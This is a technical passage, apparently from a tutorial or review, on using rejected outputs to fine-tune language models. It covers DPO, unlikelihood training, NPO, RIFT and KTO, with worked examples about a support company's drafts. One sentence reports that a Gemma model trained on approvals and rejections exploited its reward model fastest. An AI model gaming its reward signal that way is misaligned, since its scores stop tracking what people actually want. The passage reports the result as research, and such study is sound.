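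DPO's weighting adds to the problem because it gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, and a pair that a reviewer mislabelled can look the same as one of these. In the previous section's example, the weight of a correctly labelled pair fell to 0.14 at a beta of 1. With its labels reversed, the same pair would have a weight of 0.86 and affect the update about six times as much.

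### Measuring the two parts of each update

The squeezing effect describes a single negative update. Wang and colleagues argue that it can't explain a whole DPO run, in which negative and positive updates interact and the model keeps changing. They therefore measured the two kinds of update separately at several points during training.

They first trained a model to the end and collected its answers to prompts that it hadn't seen in training. Then they went back to copies of the model saved earlier in the run. At each one, they split the DPO update into the part that raises approved outputs and the part that lowers rejected ones, and computed a score for each part:

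$$\delta = \nabla L_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{part}}$$

$L_{\text{end}}$ is the imitation loss on the finished model's answers. The score is positive if this part of the update moves the model towards those answers and negative if it moves the model away. The scores closely matched the actual changes after one full update.

On new prompts from the dataset used for training, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part had no clear steering effect. On unfamiliar prompts from another dataset about helpfulness, the positive part also moved the model towards its final answers early in training, but the negative part moved it away. Later, the negative part moved the model towards those answers and the positive part moved it away. This reversal happened between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and Pythia-2.8B showed a similar pattern.

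Wang and colleagues tested whether the part of training that moves the model away from its final answers hinders it. In one experiment they removed the negative part early in training, and in another they removed the positive part later. Both changes lowered the models' win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred their answers. The researchers conclude that the opposing part acts as a regularizer, which keeps the other part from pulling the model too far.

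This is reasonable evidence that rejections do more than redistribute probability as one squeezing update would suggest. It is less clear that they teach the model anything specific about unfamiliar prompts. The final answers are whatever the finished model wrote, so a positive score doesn't show that an update improved them. The pattern also depends on the training method. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part opposed the final answers at every point measured, which Wang and colleagues interpret as keeping the model open to alternatives.

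### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to add an imitation term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term depends on the approved output's own probability, so the loss now rises if both outputs' probabilities fall by the same factor. The term also keeps raising the approved output's probability after the pair's DPO weight has shrunk. In the refusal experiment, adding it prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that approved outputs largely held their probability under a loss with an imitation term, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside its training. The study had no comparison run without the term, so that result can't show how much displacement the term prevented. Like ordinary imitation, the term also raises the probability of flawed drafts that reviewers approved.

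Fresh on-policy data address the problem of rejected outputs that were already unlikely. If the model in training wrote the rejected drafts, it probably gives them a reasonable probability, and lowering them causes less squeezing. The blender example shows another benefit. Suppose the company reviews one draft and lowers it if the reviewer rejects it. Averaged over many drafts, the change in the logit of reply $i$ is

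$$\Delta z_i = R\,p_i - q_i\,(1-a_i)$$

where $q_i$ is that reply's share of the reviewed drafts, $a_i$ is its approval probability and $R$ is the overall rejection rate.

| Who wrote the reviewed drafts? | Complete | Vague | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| An older model (10% complete, 30% vague, 60% wrong) | +0.13 | +0.20 | −0.33 |

With fresh drafts, $q_i$ equals $p_i$ and the change simplifies to $p_i(a_i - A)$, where $A$ is the overall approval rate. Every kind of reply with above-average approval goes up, and here the best kind goes up most. Common replies gain more from the rejection of other drafts, but reviewers also reject them more often, and the two effects balance. The effects don't balance with the older model's drafts, so vague replies gain more than complete ones.

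If a company has only old rejections, it can first fine-tune the model on both the approved and the rejected outputs and then run DPO. The first step teaches the model to write the rejected outputs, which makes them likely enough for DPO to lower their probability without as much squeezing. Ren and Sutherland compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the responses of the model trained on both 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%.

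On-policy data don't solve the problem of similar pairs. The refusal experiment trained each model on responses it had written just beforehand, and the refusal rate still collapsed. A model that usually gives one kind of answer will tend to produce pairs in which both answers are of that kind.

Filtering deals with this directly by removing pairs whose outputs are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length because longer outputs affect the raw score. This raised refusal rates more than training on the full dataset with an imitation term added to DPO. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss for a company that needs several reviews to get each pair. A less wasteful first step might be to drop pairs in which both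 drafts are of the same kind, since these tended to have the highest scores. However, this also removes the pairs that could teach the model to tell a good refusal from a slightly better one.

Wang and colleagues instead change the strength of the two parts during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

The $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ part of the loss raises the probability of approved outputs, and the $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ part lowers the probability of rejected ones. The setting $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1, so training begins with approved outputs alone and gradually shifts to rejected ones. When $\lambda_t$ is one half, the loss is ordinary DPO.

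Wang and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.5 preferred each model's answers to those of the same model before preference training. Ordinary DPO won 72% of comparisons with Qwen3-1.7B and 67% with Llama3-8B. Alternative versions of the schedule, with the shift at different times, won 84% to 88% with Qwen and 70% to 78% with Llama. The gains were consistent across three training runs, but the researchers didn't correct for answer length, and AI judges often favour longer answers.

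The reason for these gains is also less clear than the results. Removing the negative part early made ordinary DPO worse, yet the best schedule for Qwen leaves it out for the first 100 steps. The schedule may help because it also doubles the weight of the positive part during those steps and adds the negative part later. It then drops the positive part completely, from step 200 with Qwen and from step 60 with Llama, and trains only on lowering the probability of rejected outputs. The DPO weight still restrains those updates, but a company that tried this would want to watch for the repetition and narrowing that squeezing can cause.

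## Using a rejection that has no approved counterpart

If the support company reviews one draft per message, 1,000 drafts like those in the blender example give it 460 approvals and 540 rejections, but no preference pairs for DPO. Imitation uses only the approvals, but several other methods can also use the rejections. Those that retrain the model on rejected outputs all need some way to stop lowering those outputs' probabilities. Plain lowering, which just minimises a rejected output's log-probability, pushes its logit down by $1-p$, so the push gets stronger as the output's probability $p$ falls.

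### Lowering the rejected output directly

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their remedy was a loss that penalises unwanted tokens:

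$$\text{loss} = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c} \log\,(1 - p(c))$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct next token, $x_t$. The second, the unlikelihood term, penalises each unwanted token $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct one. In the second version, the model writes a continuation and training penalises the tokens in any repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 updates with the second version reduced repetition substantially.

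The unlikelihood term can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the unwanted token's probability $p$ is zero. Its update has the same direction as plain lowering but is multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. The push on the token's logit is therefore $p$ instead of $1-p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

This works less well for a rejected reply. The loss has almost no effect when applied to the whole reply, because the exact wording of a long reply already has a tiny probability. A developer could apply it to each token separately, but this would also penalise acceptable parts, such as the greeting and the apology. Welleck and colleagues had a rule that identified the exact tokens at fault, but rejecting a whole reply doesn't identify them.

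Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed a loss for whole outputs. They were working on unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data, such as someone's private details. They took the DPO loss and dropped the approved output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

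The update is again plain lowering, multiplied here by a weight that depends on how far the output has already fallen:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi(y_l \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi(y_l \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

| Fall in the rejected reply's log-probability | Weight, beta = 1 | Weight, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 (a tenth as likely) | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 10 (1/22,000 as likely) | 0.0001 | 0.54 |
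| 50 | Practically 0 | 0.01 |

The right beta depends on output length. In a hundred-token reply, the log-probability falls by about 10 when each token becomes 10% less likely. With a beta of 1, training would nearly stop at that point. As beta approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method amounts to simply lowering the probability of rejected outputs.

The weight slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under plain lowering, but only logarithmically under NPO.

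The test used a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and now had to forget some of them while remembering the rest. Simply lowering the probability of the answers to be forgotten soon reduced the model to gibberish. When the goal was to forget 1% of the authors, this method's forgetting was best after six updates and then got much worse. Negative preference optimization (NPO) was far more stable, and it worked best with an added imitation loss on the authors to be remembered. For 10% of the authors, this combination was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's other abilities. A moderate imitation term also improved the forgetting itself, perhaps because it preserved the usual form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

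The support company could do something similar by imitating its approved drafts for other messages. However, after unlearning, the best models answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong facts. That is acceptable if the aim is to forget, but a reply to a customer about a refund needs the right date to pass review. Wang and colleagues found that NPO updates consistently moved small Llama models towards the answers they gave at the end of training. Rejections alone can therefore steer a model in a stable direction, but not necessarily a good one.

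### Giving rejected outputs a negative weight

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from rejection sampling, with an automatic check to select the correct answers. Discarding the wrong answers can waste most of the data. On one set of mathematics problems, 20,765 of the 32,000 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were wrong. RIFT keeps the wrong answers and gives each a reward of −0.2, while each correct answer gets a reward of 1.

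The obvious approach is to multiply the fine-tuning loss by the reward, but for a wrong answer this is just a weaker form of plain lowering, with no minimum. Liu and colleagues replace the logarithm for wrong answers with the probability itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\left[r \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\left[r\,\pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

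Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. With $r = -0.2$, a wrong answer adds between 0 and 0.2 to the loss, so lowering its probability further when it is already near zero barely reduces the loss.

The next table compares the push on the logit of a single rejected token that starts with a probability of 90%. The RIFT column leaves out the factor of 0.2.

| Current probability | Plain lowering | Unlikelihood | NPO, beta = 1 | RIFT |
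|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All three alternatives weaken as the model gives the token a lower probability. Unlikelihood is by far the strongest on a token that the model is confident about, which helps if the model is wrong but does harm if the rejection was a mistake.

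RIFT doesn't need pairs or a reference model, so it uses less memory: 20 GB to train the Qwen model, compared with 43 GB for DPO. But its formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which creates the same difficulty as a whole-reply unlikelihood loss. A developer would have to apply it token by token or use an average probability per token. When Liu and colleagues changed the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8, average accuracy stayed at about 37%. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the penalty has little effect.

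Even without this difficulty, a reward of −0.2 barely changes the ideal outcome. If we treat each kind of blender draft as a single output, RIFT's loss is smallest when the model writes 42% complete, 52% vague and 6% wrong replies, compared with 39%, 54% and 7% for imitation. A reward of −1 gives 52%, 43% and 5%. If the check never makes a mistake, both methods have the same ideal outcome, because imitation already gives wrong answers no probability. Liu and colleagues still report better accuracy with RIFT than with imitation, so any benefit from the wrong answers must come from how training proceeds with limited data.

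### KTO and the reference point

In *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for single verdicts. They based it on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

Let $s$ be the change in an output's log-probability since training began, and $z$ the reference point. In the form used by *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, the losses are

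$$\text{approved: } \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(s - z))\right] \qquad \text{rejected: } \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - s))\right]$$

The settings $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable outputs. The reference point is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $s$ over the model's current outputs. An approved output therefore counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than this average. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, averages the divergence over all prompts to get one shared reference point.

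Suppose one round of imitation has shifted the blender mix to 39% complete, 54% vague and 7% wrong. The reference point is now 0.21. Complete replies have gained 0.67 and vague ones 0.08, while wrong ones have lost 1.53. Vague replies are slightly more likely than at the start, but their gain is below the reference point.

Reviewers' verdicts vary, so the same kind of draft appears among both the approvals and the rejections. If reviewers approve an output with probability $a$, its average loss is a constant minus

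$$\left[a\lambda_D - (1-a)\lambda_U\right]\,\sigma(\beta(s-z))$$

Training therefore raises the output relative to the reference point if its approval odds, $a/(1-a)$, are higher than $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$, and lowers it if they are lower. With equal weights, the threshold is an approval probability of 50%. In the blender example, KTO would raise complete replies, lower wrong ones, and do neither to vague ones, which are exactly at the threshold.

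The weights therefore matter when reviewers approve almost everything. In the earlier example with 95.3% approval, reviewers approved 99% of complete replies, 97% of vague ones and 90% of wrong ones. With equal weights, all three are far above the threshold, so the rejections have little influence. If each rejection counts about 20 times as much as an approval, the two groups have equal total weight and the threshold rises to 95.3%. Training then makes complete and vague replies more likely and wrong ones less likely.

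KTO pushes hardest on an output at the reference point, and the push weakens as the output moves away in either direction. Like the NPO weight, this limits how far KTO lowers rejected outputs. But KTO also puts little weight on a rejected output that has become much more likely than average, whereas NPO gives it up to twice its starting weight. KTO may therefore leave a serious error uncorrected or limit the effect of a mistaken rejection, and the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases.

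Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one approval and one rejection. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the approved outputs. They also tested an even simpler method, a version of PPO on fixed data with a reward of 1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one. This method performed as well as DPO on all but the largest model, although it was sensitive to its settings.

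These results suggest that verdicts on single outputs can be enough, but data made by splitting pairs are unusually well balanced. Each prompt has one approved and one rejected output, whereas at a review gate most approvals come from easy prompts and most rejections from hard ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO's success doesn't depend on the data having come from pairs. Like DPO, KTO needs a reference model.

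### Learning from rejections alone

A developer might have no approvals at all, perhaps because the company recorded only complaints. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, show how to learn from rejections alone. The approved drafts are simply all the drafts minus the rejected ones, so the quantity that imitation maximises can be split in two:

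$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,a \log \pi = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}} \log \pi - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(1-a) \log \pi$$

The first term on the right rewards the model for staying close to the reference model, and the second penalises rejected drafts. Neither requires an approval. Written as an average over the rejected drafts, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] - c\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

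The coefficient $c$ has a different role from beta in DPO, although the paper uses the same letter for both. The KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in DPO's objective. This divergence becomes very large if the model stops producing something that the reference model often writes, which prevents the collapse that simply lowering the probability of rejected outputs can cause.

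In theory, $c$ should be 1 divided by the rejection rate. For the blender message this is 1/0.54, or about 1.85, and other values give different ideal mixes:

| $c$ | Complete | Vague | Wrong | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 53% |
| 1.85 | 39% | 54% | 7% | 63% |
| 1.7 | 43% | 55% | 1% | 67% |

Setting the coefficient to its theoretical value gives the same result as one round of imitation. A model can therefore learn as much from rejections alone as from approvals alone, if the developer knows what the model wrote before anyone reviewed it. A slightly lower coefficient removes more wrong replies. Below 1.67, though, making wrong replies rarer can keep increasing the objective indefinitely, and training becomes unstable.

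Experiments agree with this fairly well. Abdolmaleki and colleagues mostly labelled the better half of the outputs as approved and the worse half as rejected, so the theoretical coefficient was 2. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, learning from rejected outputs alone required a coefficient above 1, while learning from approved outputs alone worked at any coefficient they tried.

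One of their experiments resembles a review gate because each recorded situation had only one action and one label. The task was to stack blocks with a simulated robot arm. Imitating all the recorded actions, good and bad, earned a reward of 24. Adding the approvals raised this to 26, adding the rejections instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers point out that they chose labelled actions with few good examples and many bad ones to make the effect strong.

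Another experiment used the language model Gemma 2B, with labels from a reward model instead of people. The model could learn from approved outputs alone or rejected outputs alone, but it learned fastest from both together. The version trained on both was also the quickest to exploit the reward model, and its results in a separate comparison by GPT-4 fell partway through training.

The main practical requirement is a good estimate of the KL divergence. For a language model, the developer can calculate it from the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position. Otherwise they would need many samples from the reference model.

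### Withholding weak drafts

The company could also leave the language model unchanged and train a separate model to estimate the chance that a reviewer will approve a draft. Software then withholds drafts that are unlikely to be approved. This method uses both approvals and rejections and can't damage the language model, but it also can't make the language model write better drafts.

The threshold should depend on how much time a draft saves. In the framework of Mozannar and colleagues, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above

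$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{delay}}{\text{writing time} - \text{editing time}}$$

where the delay is the time a person spends waiting for the suggestion. Suppose an employee takes one minute to check a draft, one minute to polish an approved one and six minutes to write a reply from scratch, and there is no delay. The threshold is 1/(6 − 1), or 20%. A perfect predictor would withhold all the wrong replies, which have a 10% chance of approval. Employees would then review 700 drafts instead of 1,000 and approve 61% of them.

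On the Copilot data, Mozannar and colleagues used two predictors. The first took only the programmer's code and recent actions as input, so the system could sometimes rule out a suggestion before generating it. The second also took the suggestion as input. With the strict threshold that hid about 25% of suggestions, the system could rule out about half of the hidden ones before Copilot generated them.

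A looser threshold hid 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Part of the overestimate comes from an arithmetic mistake. Programmers had accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, which is 4.6% of all suggestions, but the calculation subtracts only 4.6% of the accepted ones. The correct rate is 38%. The filter would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted.

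Using the same predictor to choose between suggestions is riskier. If each line of a seven-line function has a 90% chance of being right, the first line is right 90% of the time but the whole function only 48%. A system that picks the suggestion most likely to be accepted would therefore tend to offer fragments. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by taking 164 programming problems with known solutions and scoring every opening portion of each solution. When the prompt already included some of the code, the highest-scoring portion was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, and it was a single token for at least 40. The predictor had been trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may explain part of the bias toward short suggestions.

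### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses acceptances and rejections to retrain the model itself. Its Tab feature, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, suggests a programmer's predicted next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) describes the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post written with Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov.

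According to the post, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter in 2022 that apparently hid suggestions with less than a 15% chance of acceptance. Cursor instead wanted its model to avoid producing poor suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method. This type of reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs with positive rewards and lowers the probability of outputs with negative ones.

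Jain gives a simplified version of the rewards. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing nothing is better whenever the chance is below 25%. A developer who wanted a different threshold $t$ could use rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

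The option to show nothing avoids one of the main problems with unpaired rejections. Normally, making one bad suggestion less likely may make another bad one more likely. Here, the model can shift that probability to showing nothing, which is never worse than showing an unwanted suggestion. A support model could have the same option if it could pass a message to an employee without drafting a reply.

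The method needs on-policy data, because its estimate of the best update is correct only for suggestions from the current model. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect enough responses for the next update. With fresh data, the push against a bad suggestion also weakens as the model produces it less often, because programmers have fewer chances to reject it. On average, the push on its logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the suggestion's own probability, as in RIFT's column of the table.

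Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions than before, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Almost all of the benefit is that they have fewer suggestions to dismiss. For example, if programmers had accepted 250 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept 253 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537.

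These are the company's own figures, and the post doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models. It also doesn't compare the new model with the old one plus a filter, which might have removed many of the same suggestions.

*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) reports a comparison of this kind at Meta. The system completes words as people type, and its reward has a similar structure. Showing nothing earns 0, longer accepted suggestions earn more, and every suggestion carries a penalty for the time spent reading it. By the paper's default estimates, a five-character suggestion is worth showing if it has a 10% chance of acceptance, well below Cursor's 25%. In simulations with a user who typed perfectly and accepted every correct suggestion, the researchers found no evidence that reinforcement learning increased typing speed more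 than a fixed confidence threshold did.

That is a reason to try a filter first, but it doesn't show that Cursor's training was unnecessary. The Meta system learned only which of a language model's existing suggestions to show and when to show them, while Cursor changed the model that writes them. Chitnis and colleagues also doubt that typing speed is the right goal, because earlier research found that people often like suggestions that slow them down.

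### Adding a reason to the verdict

All these methods apply a rejection to the whole output, even when most of it is fine. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of RIFT. A long solution may fail because of one small mistake, but training penalises the correct steps too. They suggest rewarding individual steps instead. At a review gate, a reviewer could provide similar information by saying why they rejected the output.

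Suppose an employee rejects a hundred-token reply because the refund date, which takes up three tokens, is wrong. If the employee gives no reason, plain lowering reduces the probability of all hundred tokens. Training on approved drafts may raise many of the other 97 again, since those drafts contain the same greetings and apologies, but unusual wording may not appear in any of them. If the employee marks the date, the developer can apply the unlikelihood loss to only those three tokens.

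Even a reason chosen from a short list would be useful. If employees picked "wrong policy", "too vague" or "other" when they rejected a blender draft, the company could give wrong policies a larger negative weight than vagueness because they do more harm.

A written reason can also help the model produce a redraft that an employee approves, which can then be paired with the rejected output as a preference pair. More specific reasons help more. "Wrong refund date" identifies the error but doesn't include the correct information, so "the refund takes five working days" is more useful for the redraft.

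## Whether rejected outputs add anything that approved ones lack

The argument for training on rejections depends on three claims:

1. Rejected outputs contain information that approved outputs lack.
2. Training can transfer that information to the model.
3. The gain is larger than the company would get by spending the same effort on more approved outputs.

Each claim could be wrong independently. Rejections might contain useful information that DPO transfers badly, or they might help less than a few hundred extra approvals would. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a program checked final answers or a reward model scored outputs. Human verdicts differ from these automated checks and scores, so the results may not apply to a review gate.

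### What approvals alone can show

With unlimited reviews, rejected drafts would add almost no information. The approved drafts are the reference model's drafts reweighted by approval probability, so comparing the two distributions recovers that probability up to a constant:

$$a(x,y) = A(x)\,\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For the blender message, complete replies make up 20% of the model's drafts and 39% of the approved ones, so their share is multiplied by 1.96. The shares of vague and wrong replies are multiplied by 1.09 and 0.22. These factors are in the ratio 9 to 5 to 1, the same as the approval probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%.

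The constant $A(x)$ is the overall approval rate for the prompt. Without it, the company couldn't tell whether reviewers approve the three kinds of reply 90%, 50% and 10% of the time or 18%, 10% and 2% of the time. This matters for DPO, whose target depends on the approval odds. The odds for a complete reply are nine times those for a vague one in the first case, but only about twice in the second. The company can find $A(x)$ by counting the rejections for each prompt. Even if it deleted the text of every rejected draft, it could use that count to work out how often each kind of reply had appeared among the rejected drafts.

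Real companies have a limited number of reviews, so rejected drafts can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 99% of complete replies, 97% of vague ones and 90% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, they approve 953, of which 270 are wrong, and reject 47, of which 30 are wrong. If reviewers paid no attention to quality, about 286 of the approved drafts and 14 of the rejected ones would be wrong. The actual counts each differ from these by 16. Chance alone would typically move the count among the 953 approved drafts by about 14, but the count among the 47 rejected drafts by only about 3. The reviewers' objection to wrong replies is therefore obvious from the rejected drafts but barely detectable from the approved ones.

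More generally, suppose a share $p$ of the model's drafts has some feature, and the company reviews $n$ drafts. If it keeps only the approved ones, the number with the feature has a chance variance of about $nA\,p(1-p)$. If it keeps every draft with its verdict, it knows exactly how many had the feature, so the only remaining chance is in which of them passed. The variance falls to about $nA(1-A)\,p(1-p)$. To detect a small difference in approval equally well, a company that ignores its rejections therefore needs more reviews by a factor of

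$$\frac{1}{1-A}$$

The factor is one divided by the rejection rate, so it is 1.9 when reviewers approve 46% of drafts and 21 when they approve 95.3%. It measures how clearly the records show what reviewers want, but a training method may use only part of that information.

Rejections could also help because of how the loss uses them. Even with unlimited data, DPO favours very good outputs over good ones more strongly than imitation does. This difference disappears if outputs are approved or rejected by an automatic check that never makes mistakes, so when rejections help in experiments with such a check, the reason must be limited data or the way training proceeds.

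### Good outputs that the model rarely writes

Tajwar and colleagues compared methods with and without a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of bad outputs, on several tasks. The simplest task used ten-token outputs, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a known reward. In one version, the reward was highest for tokens that the starting model seldom chose. IPO, which has a negative gradient, did better than imitating the best of several outputs. Imitation did almost as well as IPO once the researchers added a term that lowered the probability of bad outputs, so the negative gradient seems to explain most of the difference.

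In the other version, the reward was highest for tokens the model already favoured, and the best method without a negative gradient came closer to matching IPO. When the researchers shortened the outputs in this version to a single token, best-of-$n$ imitation beat IPO.

The same pattern held for language models trained to write responses of a certain length. DPO did much better than imitation when the goal was the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely wrote, but the two did about equally well when the goal was the average length in the data, which it often wrote. On two general instruction datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO improved the model more than imitating the preferred responses did. Reward models scored the results on both datasets, so this is only indirect evidence about human approval.

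Imitation on these datasets also raised the probability of the dispreferred responses, even though the models never trained on them. An example from Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, helps explain this. When a model is asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, a right answer ends in 9.9, and a wrong answer has the same wording but ends in 9.11. Suppose the answers share nine tokens, each with a probability of 80%, and the model is equally likely to end either way. Each answer then has a probability of about 7%. If imitation raises each shared token to 90% and the right ending to 70%, the probability of the right answer rises to 27%. The probability of the wrong answer also rises, to 12%, because the model now uses the shared wording more often.

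In DPO, by contrast, the tokens this pair shares appear in the same context in both answers, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and the update comes only from the endings. The pair shows where the mistake is, which neither answer does alone. But pairs of very similar answers can also cause likelihood displacement.

For the support company, the important number is how often the model already writes a good reply. If one draft in five is complete, as in the blender example, 1,000 reviews provide 180 complete replies to imitate. If only one in 200 were complete, the same reviews would provide four or five, and imitation would mostly copy mediocre drafts. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh drafts from the current model also help most when good replies are rare, and that combining them with DPO worked better than using either alone. A review gate supplies fresh drafts as long as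 the company keeps updating the model.

### Learning from wrong answers in mathematics

Mathematics suits these experiments because a program can check the final answer. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, estimated how much extra training data the wrong answers were equivalent to. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions, then fine-tuned smaller models on these problems and solutions. Errors fell slowly as the number of examples $D$ grew, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on the school-level benchmark GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH.

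The researchers then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from a fine-tuned model and kept up to four correct ones. Imitating these helped about as much as doubling the original data, while training on wrong solutions as well helped about as much as multiplying it by eight. This gain is useful, though smaller than "eight times" might suggest. By the trends above, eight times the data would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, compared with 10% and 3% for doubling it.

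The result also depended on how the wrong solutions were used. With standard DPO, which paired correct solutions with complete wrong ones, the model barely improved as the number of problems grew. Like RIFT, standard DPO also penalises the correct steps in a wrong solution. The successful version found the first step after which the model usually failed to reach the right answer, and used the solution only up to that step as the rejected output. To find this step, the model has to continue the solution from different points, and a program has to check each continuation's final answer. A reviewer can't do this for every draft, but may be able to mark where a draft goes wrong.

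Training on wrong solutions also helped correct the model's tendency to imitate bad steps. Some solutions contain an irrelevant or mistaken step but still reach the right answer, so the automatic check accepts them. When Setlur and colleagues trained the model on more and more of its own accepted solutions to a fixed set of problems, its performance sometimes stopped improving or got worse because it had learned these steps too.

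### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied the effects of right and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight fresh answers to each problem and checking them automatically. One version only raised the probability of right answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. PPO and GRPO used both kinds of answer.

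Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on right answers alone improved its accuracy on the first attempt. But when the models got more than eight attempts at each problem, the trained model was less likely than the original to solve it at least once. Training on wrong answers alone gave similar accuracy on the first attempt, and that model still matched or beat the original with 256 attempts.

The difference was larger with Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained and tested with thinking mode off. The table shows its results on the MATH test problems.

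| Qwen3-4B | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, thinking mode on | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| Trained on wrong answers alone, thinking mode off | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Trained with GRPO, thinking mode off | 93.9% | 98.2% |

Training on right answers alone did not improve this model and made it significantly worse on two of the three benchmarks. The first row shows that the model could already solve these problems in another mode. Lowering the probability of wrong answers may have worked so well because that probability could shift to better answers the model could already produce.

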